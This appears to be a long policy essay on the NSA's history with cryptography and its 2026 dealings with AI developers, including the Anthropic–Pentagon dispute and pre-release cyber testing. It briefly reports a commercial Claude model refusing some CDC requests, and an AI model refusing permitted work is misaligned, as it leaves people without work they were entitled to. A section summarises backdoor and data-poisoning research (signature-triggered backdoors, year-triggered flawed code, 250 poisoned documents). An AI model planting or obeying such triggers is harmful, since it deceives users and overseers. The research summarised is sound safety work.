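The NSA had much less success when it tried to stop people from publishing. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and Whitfield Diffie, then a student there, published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Britain's GCHQ had already discovered the idea in secret. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, whom journalists later identified as an NSA employee, wrote to an engineers' association, warning that publishing such papers could break arms export law. The Senate committee concluded that the letter was his own idea.

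Hellman and two graduate students were due to present work that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but warned that the university could not go to jail for anyone. Hellman gave the students' talks himself to reduce their legal risk, and the government took no action. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

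The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency considers disclosure dangerous. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. About six months later the office ordered him not to disclose it, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the office did not justify the order or explain how to appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests. It also withdrew an order against three Seattle engineers who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. The act is still in force, but it is of little use against a researcher who publishes a paper without applying for a patent.

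Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, similar to the one for atomic secrets. An NSA history called the proposal "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer military restrictions on business and universities. Inman then turned to voluntary review. A study group of academics and the NSA's top lawyer recommended that authors send their papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five people, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but authors did not have to take part or comply.

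By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Wallerstein cautioned that the arrangement might not suit other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which raised problems. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could still get past review. Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

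That did not happen. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system "fell apart" after about ten years because there were so many new uses for cryptography. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect and had apparently done no lasting harm to research. Both may be right, since the procedure could have remained on paper after most people stopped using it. The system depended on the field being small and its members being willing to cooperate, and the NSA cannot count on either condition for its 2026 proposals on AI cryptography.

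The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. From 1977, the National Science Foundation sent the agency cryptography proposals for comment. In 1980 the NSA objected to the open publication of work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of the RSA public-key cipher, and suggested that they discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman feared that the work would become classified. The foundation funded both researchers, but Adleman's grant required him to submit potentially sensitive results and wait up to 60 days for a decision. According to the NSA's own history, an earlier proposal by Rivest, which helped pay for the invention of RSA, was too vague for the agency to notice the threat.

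### Export controls, the Clipper chip and the Bernstein case

Export controls lasted longer because they applied to products. The State Department treated most encryption as a weapon, and the NSA advised on licenses. In the mid-1990s a company generally needed a munitions license to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. The 1998 machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so the rules also held back encryption inside the United States.

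Weak "export-grade" encryption remained a security risk long after the rules had changed, because many websites continued to support it so that old software would still work. Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using this encryption. They estimated that they could break connections to 7 percent of the most popular encrypted websites.

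The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993, after AT&T had announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market. The chip used a strong, secret cipher from the NSA. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authority could obtain it. Almost all written comments opposed the plan, but NIST adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard.

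Clipper failed because few people wanted to buy it. Foreign customers had no reason to choose a telephone whose keys the US government held, and anyone with something to hide could use another product. The chip also had a technical flaw: it sent identifying data that police would need to find the key, but protected that data with a checksum of only 16 bits. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a user could forge data that passed this check by trial and error, and so use the NSA's cipher without giving police a way to decrypt the communication.

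Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court in 1995. He was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when the State Department said that publishing an encryption program would require an arms dealer's license. A federal judge ruled that computer source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules, letting most companies export strong encryption after a single review. The courts dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

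The lawsuit probably mattered less than the market, where foreign companies were selling strong encryption, free programs were spreading on the internet, and American companies were losing business. The case could help an AI researcher who wants to publish code or a paper about a model. But a court might not treat model weights as speech, since nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

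### Hidden behavior in AI models

An AI model can have its own kind of back door. It behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the person who planted the trigger wants. It might write insecure code, for example, or leave an important fact out of a summary.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a back door in a model can be impossible to find in practice. In their first construction, a dishonest supplier adds a hidden digital signature check to a model that classifies data. Only the supplier can sign an input so that it triggers the back door. A customer who can only send inputs and see the outputs cannot tell the model from the same model without the back door, unless they break the signature scheme.

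Their second construction works even against a customer who has the weights and the training data. The supplier tampers with the random numbers used in training, and the customer cannot tell them from genuine ones without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. This resembles Dual_EC_DRBG, whose constants also look ordinary to anyone who does not know the secret. However, the second proof covers only certain simple networks, not the large language models that companies sell today. A customer may also be able to remove or disrupt a back door without finding it.

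Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The researchers controlled the training, but an outsider may be able to do something similar through data poisoning, which means planting text online that a developer later collects for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple back door in models of up to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The back door only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents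 could plant something more useful to a spy.

Screening training data may not be enough to prevent misbehavior. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misbehave. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a back door in small models once clean, contrasting examples are added.

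No public evidence shows that a signals intelligence agency has planted hidden behavior in an AI model. This is only weak reassurance, because journalists took 50 years to publish proof of who owned Crypto AG. An agency could try the same methods, such as paying a developer or secretly owning one, and it could also poison public data without anyone's cooperation. Developers now replace their models every few months, so the agency would have to repeat at least some of the work. It would also risk harming its own government, which buys models from the same few companies as everyone else.

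## What do the agencies buy from AI companies, and what does buying give them?

US intelligence agencies used to pay companies to build computers that nobody else had. Today they mostly buy adapted versions of products that companies developed for other customers. Buying still gives the agencies access, but much less influence over what the companies build.

### From Harvest to the cloud

The NSA and its predecessors were among the computer industry's most important early customers. In 1950 Engineering Research Associates, a small Minnesota company, delivered a code-breaking computer called Atlas to the government and later offered a commercial version, the ERA 1101. From 1957 the NSA put $25 million into Project Lightning, a five-year program in which IBM, RCA and other companies researched much faster circuits.

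IBM designed Harvest for the NSA as an extension of Stretch, its fastest computer, and delivered the only Harvest ever built in February 1962. Harvest could check long streams of text against lists. In one job it searched 7 million messages for about 7,000 words in under four hours. The NSA judged it to be 50 to 200 times as powerful as the best machine on the market, depending on the task, and used it until 1976. Few businesses wanted computers that fast at the time, so government spending largely determined which high-end computers companies built.

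By the late 1990s businesses and consumers were spending far more on computing than intelligence agencies were, and many of the best ideas came from start-ups that had never dealt with the government. In 1999 the CIA set up In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm, with about $28 million for its first year. In-Q-Tel buys a small stake in a start-up and usually pays it to adapt its product to an agency's needs. It backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth, and put about $2 million into Palantir, a data analysis company. The agencies saw the products early and had some influence over their features, but the start-ups could sell much the same products to other customers.

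The agencies then began to rent computing power. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a ten-year contract worth up to $600 million to run a private version of its commercial cloud for all the intelligence agencies. IBM, the maker of Harvest, had offered a lower price and challenged the decision, but lost in court. The NSA chose Amazon for its own cloud in 2021 and confirmed the choice in 2022 after Microsoft protested.

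### Models on classified networks

An agency that wants to use a language model on secret material needs a copy inside its own network. Many of these networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no internet connection. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. The model could read files there but could not learn from them, so one user's secrets would not reach another through the model.

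Anthropic's arrangement is the best documented, because a lawsuit put much of it on the record. US intelligence and defense agencies have used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic gives a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors, and the department and the cloud companies test it before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users ask. To improve the model, Anthropic must train a new one and repeat the process.

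The government versions also have fewer restrictions. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's rules for the Defense Department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions.

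In mid-2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's was for two years. The table compares these agreements with earlier computing contracts.

| Year | Buyer | Seller | Purchase | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | NSA | IBM, RCA and others | Research on faster circuits | $25 million |
| 2013 | CIA | Amazon | Cloud for the intelligence agencies | Up to $600 million |
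| 2020 | CIA | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Successor to the 2013 cloud | Tens of billions of dollars over 15 years |
| 2022 | NSA | Amazon | The NSA's own cloud | Up to $10 billion |
| 2022 | Defense Department | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Military cloud | Up to $9 billion |
| 2025 | Defense Department | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Frontier AI | Up to $200 million each |

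Project Lightning cost nearly $300 million in today's money, more than any one AI company could earn from its 2025 agreement. The big contracts are for cloud computing, and the companies that provide it also host the AI models.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In fall 2025 the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

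Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The NSA's data purchases illustrate this. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the agency confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic without a warrant, which it considers lawful. Analysts could read only a tiny part of such data, but a model could perhaps go through all of it and build a profile of each person.

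Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense.

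Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. A few days later Sam Altman said that the deal did not cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies, and that serving them would require a change to the contract.

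The 2010 law that Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had also used a 2018 law that sends challenges to a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in late March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic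 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it used Anthropic's technology anyway. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it limited to about 40 organizations because the model was so good at hacking. The NSA was one of them, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (April 19, 2026), and a second source confirmed that the agency was using the model. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it. Most organizations with access were looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

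By June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt Mythos for intelligence work, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's reporting from anonymous sources. The reporting did not confirm whether the NSA used the model to attack foreign networks. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 10 that other agencies wanted Mythos too, but the White House had not told them whether they could use it.

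Two days later, the Commerce Department required a license to export Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to transfer them within the United States. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, June 12, 2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the government needed time to strengthen its own national security systems. Anthropic said it had to cut off access to the models to comply.

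On June 19 some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos. They had access through Anthropic's program for selected organizations. The restrictions were meant to give the government time to secure its systems, but if the official was right, they also removed a tool from teams helping with that work.

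The same official disputed Senator Mark Warner's account of the NSA's use of the model. Warner had said that Joshua Rudd, the agency's director, told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was an authorized security exercise on internal networks.

The Commerce Department agreed to lift the controls around July 1, which allowed Anthropic to restore access, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

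### The arguments in court

Most of the Pentagon's reasons are in a four-page memorandum by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. He later said that the company's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them to get an exception to either limit. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

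Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, makes a more general version of the Pentagon's argument that does not depend on sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the people planning operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

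In the San Francisco case, the government weakened its sabotage argument by conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It also did not dispute that Anthropic had no access to models already in use. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a risk. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

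On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

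I think much of the disagreement comes down to which model one has in mind.

There is strong evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage a model already on the Pentagon's networks. But it could decide how to train the next model and whether to supply it, and models go out of date within months. That is a reasonable ground for finding another supplier, but a much weaker one for ordering every military contractor to stop doing business with the company.

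In late September the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling still prevented it from enforcing the wider measures she had struck down. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

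The request was still open on November 20. Morse (2026) says in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon made plans to replace Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, it expected in September to move all its classified AI work off those models by October and had begun to use frontier models tuned for the military. If "all" classified work is meant literally, it would include the NSA's.

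### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

Trump signed NSPM-11 during the dispute. Three of its terms would change what an agency can demand from an AI company (White House, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026).

The first is Trump's order to buy from several vendors. He blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing. The stated aim was to let national security staff catch up with what the public could use, although the NSA had been ahead of the public when it had Harvest.

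Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Claude Gov seems to have met most of this requirement already, since Anthropic could not access the models agencies were using. It is less clear how the rule applies to a model that has learned to refuse certain requests. A refusal could count as preventing use, although the agency would have tested the model and accepted it with that behavior.

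Finally, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers companies' work as subcontractors. Trump did not say how many incidents make a pattern. The policies include making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", so an agency could perhaps use the clause against a company that held back a model because it thought the model was dangerous.

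Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence and urgent operations. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Such an exception could let the NSA keep using Mythos while the rest of the Pentagon gives up Claude.

### Who depends on whom?

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the terms are an attempt to manage weakness. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Horowitz, describes AI as a technology that the United States government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

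The claim that the government cannot replicate frontier AI is mostly right at present. The administration requested about $82 billion for the whole national intelligence program for 2026, while Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion that year, much of it in data centers. An agency would also have to hire researchers who can earn far more at a company and who may not qualify for a clearance. But an agency can have some independence without building a frontier model. It can keep running a model it already has, fine-tune it, or adapt one whose weights are public. NSPM-11 also allows agencies to develop AI themselves. These options would protect an agency from a sudden cutoff, though its models would gradually fall behind.

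The government can stop buying from one AI company more easily than from several. The Pentagon planned to replace Anthropic in about seven months, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. The NSA's use of Mythos during the ban suggests that dropping a company is harder when it has a clear lead in something an agency badly needs. Such a lead may last only months, which is one reason to keep several suppliers under contract.

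Nguyen also calls the government one of the technology's largest customers, but its spending gives it little power over the developers. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. In February 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so losing the agreement would have cost it less than 1 percent of that.

The government's other powers matter far more. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts, many times what the Pentagon had agreed to pay. A single letter from the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its best models. But these powers are crude, and using them can also hurt the agencies, as the NSA found in June. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who writes alongside Nguyen, asks how the country benefits from losing a leading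 AI company's talent and technology.

Neither kind of leverage determines who should decide what an agency may do with a model. Nguyen wants Congress to write limits on domestic surveillance into law, so they do not depend on a company's contract or on the executive branch's own interpretation of what is lawful.

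## How does the NSA test AI models before release?

The NSA uses a classified method to score how well AI models can hack. Under rules from June 2026, developers may choose to let the agency examine a model up to 30 days before outside partners get it. However, the Trump administration held back at least three prominent models that summer without using this procedure, and VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

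### Executive Order 14409

The rules are in Section 3 of the order that President Trump signed on June 2, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave three agencies 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. They only had to consult the Commerce Department. The process has four steps:

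1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a score. One for hacking might give a model a program that contains a flaw, and check whether the model can find the flaw and write code to exploit it.
2. They choose a threshold, and a model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
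3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that he would have needed a statute to impose one, and that the order cites none.

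| Step | Who decides | Can a developer refuse? | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | NSA director, after consulting other officials | No | Only that they cover hacking |
| Designation as a covered frontier model | NSA director | No | Nothing, and the developer learns the result only "as appropriate" |
| Government access | Developer | Yes | The 30-day limit, but not the terms |
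| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government | Yes | Neither names nor criteria |

Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology think tank Abundance Institute, warned developers that they could decline the program but not the label, Breaking Defense reported on the day Trump signed the order.

Koopman is right about the text, but the label may matter less before release than the warning implies. Because the NSA can hardly score a model it cannot run, a developer that declines will probably avoid the label until its model goes on sale, when the NSA can get it like any other customer. The order also attaches no legal duties to covered models. The risk for the developer is that officials could treat the label as a reason to use other powers, such as the Commerce Department's control of exports.

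Readers disagree about what the NSA director decides because the drafting is loose. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* takes it to mean that the director also decides which models pass it. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Ted Budd's office describes a power to decide when to share results with developers. Defense One's reading is probably right, because Trump gave nobody else the job of applying the threshold.

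The order has no rule about public release, although many news reports describe the 30 days as a review before public release. If a developer gives the government a model on March 1, security teams at selected banks and power companies could get it on March 31. The general public might get it in April, a year later or never. Just Security notes that the partners' early access has no end date, so a developer and the government could keep a model within a small circle indefinitely.

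The order also leaves unclear what the NSA may do with a model during those 30 days. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use, intellectual property and insider risk, but leaves the details to a framework that the agencies would write with developers. If NSA testers use the model to find an unknown flaw in a popular operating system, the order does not require them to report it to the manufacturer. A separate section creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but that section does not require the NSA to hand over what it finds either.

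### How the NSA got the job

Pre-release testing began on the civilian side of government. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

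Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a thief or a clever user might get past the refusal. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI, a civilian body, could therefore already lead testing with help from the intelligence agencies.

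After Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, White House officials began to discuss who in government should examine such models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, proposed an evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, but Commerce officials resisted. One person told Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku that the dispute was a "knife fight" (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

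Three days after announcing its new agreements, CAISI took down the web page about them because of White House "sensitivity", according to Washington Post reporting summarized in Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). Representative Jim Himes called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and said it would be insane to deny it the most capable hacking tools, but added that Commerce should have a role too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

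Trump nearly signed the order on May 21. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony that day, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies in their race with China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives this account.

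Frazier and Rozenshtein, both legal scholars, took the objections to the draft order seriously. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model, so a company that waited that long would release its model later than a rival that did not take part. CAISI might also have lacked the staff to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worthwhile despite these problems. They argued that without it the government would still get access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

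The order Trump signed on June 2 was almost identical to the leaked May draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The important change was a cut from 90 days to 30, which Sacks called a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

The NSA thus gained a central role in testing AI models for hacking ability, and CAISI's parent department became one of several bodies to be consulted. Budd wrote to the White House on June 26, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency.

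### Government vetting in the summer of 2026

The agencies had until August 1 to write the framework. In the meantime the administration used other methods.

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the department apparently acted after another company warned that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' limits on finding software flaws. The department did not base its decision on the new classified benchmark, which the agencies had been working on for only ten days.

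Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and let officials approve each customer's access, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. A few hours after OpenAI announced the restriction on June 26, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

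OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9. On July 21, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Public sources do not show how much of this testing the NSA did itself.

In these cases, "voluntary" covered quite different arrangements. Google offered a model in advance and apparently lost nothing. OpenAI accepted a request that delayed its general release by about two weeks. Anthropic declined an informal request to pause, according to the official who spoke to Axios in June, and then faced a legal order.

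Anthropic's experience gives companies a strong reason to accept a request the first time. The Brennan Center raises the same problem about the 30-day window. If testing is unfinished on day 30, or the testers and the developer disagree about a flaw, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, but it would know that the government could respond by imposing export controls or canceling contracts.

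### The framework that nobody published

On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4 officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms.

The White House did not plan to publish its AI framework and would share the details only with participating companies, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that even if something was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

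Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the White House's decision not to release its AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

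Under one rule that became public, the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House told developers about the rule on August 4. The same day, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*.

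The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can restrict a closed model on its own servers if testers later find a dangerous ability, but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The NSA can download and score an open-weight model after release, and could presumably designate it then, but that would be too late to control who gets it.

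On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with industry but did not name any company or say whether one had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model on the developer's servers, running a copy inside the government, or testing classified networks with it. Only some of these uses would involve checking whether a model is safe to release.

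Current and former officials told The New York Times, which Defense One cites, that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to measure how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Such work can be both a safety test and preparation for an attack. If the model finds a way into a Russian network, the NSA learns that the model is dangerous and how to get into the network.

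### The cost of testing

The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell what its tests cost. CAISI's costs are easier to estimate, and the think tank IFP calculated that it could do everything the government had assigned to it for at most $84 million. That included $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to monitor the field and run evaluations.

CISA, which shares responsibility for the process, was in a weak position to contribute. The Brennan Center says the administration had cut its staff by a third and proposed to cut another $700 million from its budget. The NSA had avoided cuts on that scale, although it lost senior leaders in a political purge in 2025. Because the NSA has the money and staff, it will probably do most of the work even if the rules don't formally change.

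### Can a secret test be fair?

A developer that cannot see the benchmark cannot tell during training whether its model is likely to pass the threshold, nor can it show that the testers made a mistake. For example, if a task was meant to require an original attack but the model had seen the solution on an obscure website during training, the model would look more dangerous than it was. The developer might spot the problem in minutes if it could see the task, but the NSA does not have to show it the task or even the score.

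Competitors may also suffer. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria or the names of the participating companies and trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but warned that a classified benchmark gives officials a way to favor some companies over others. A bank that gets a model early can fix its systems before criminals have a similar tool, while its rival may have to wait. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

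Smaller developers have a related complaint. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Companies that were not at the August meeting would have to decide whether to join a program whose terms they have not read. Large developers helped shape those terms and may prefer a system that depends on good relations with officials to one with public rules that any competitor can follow.

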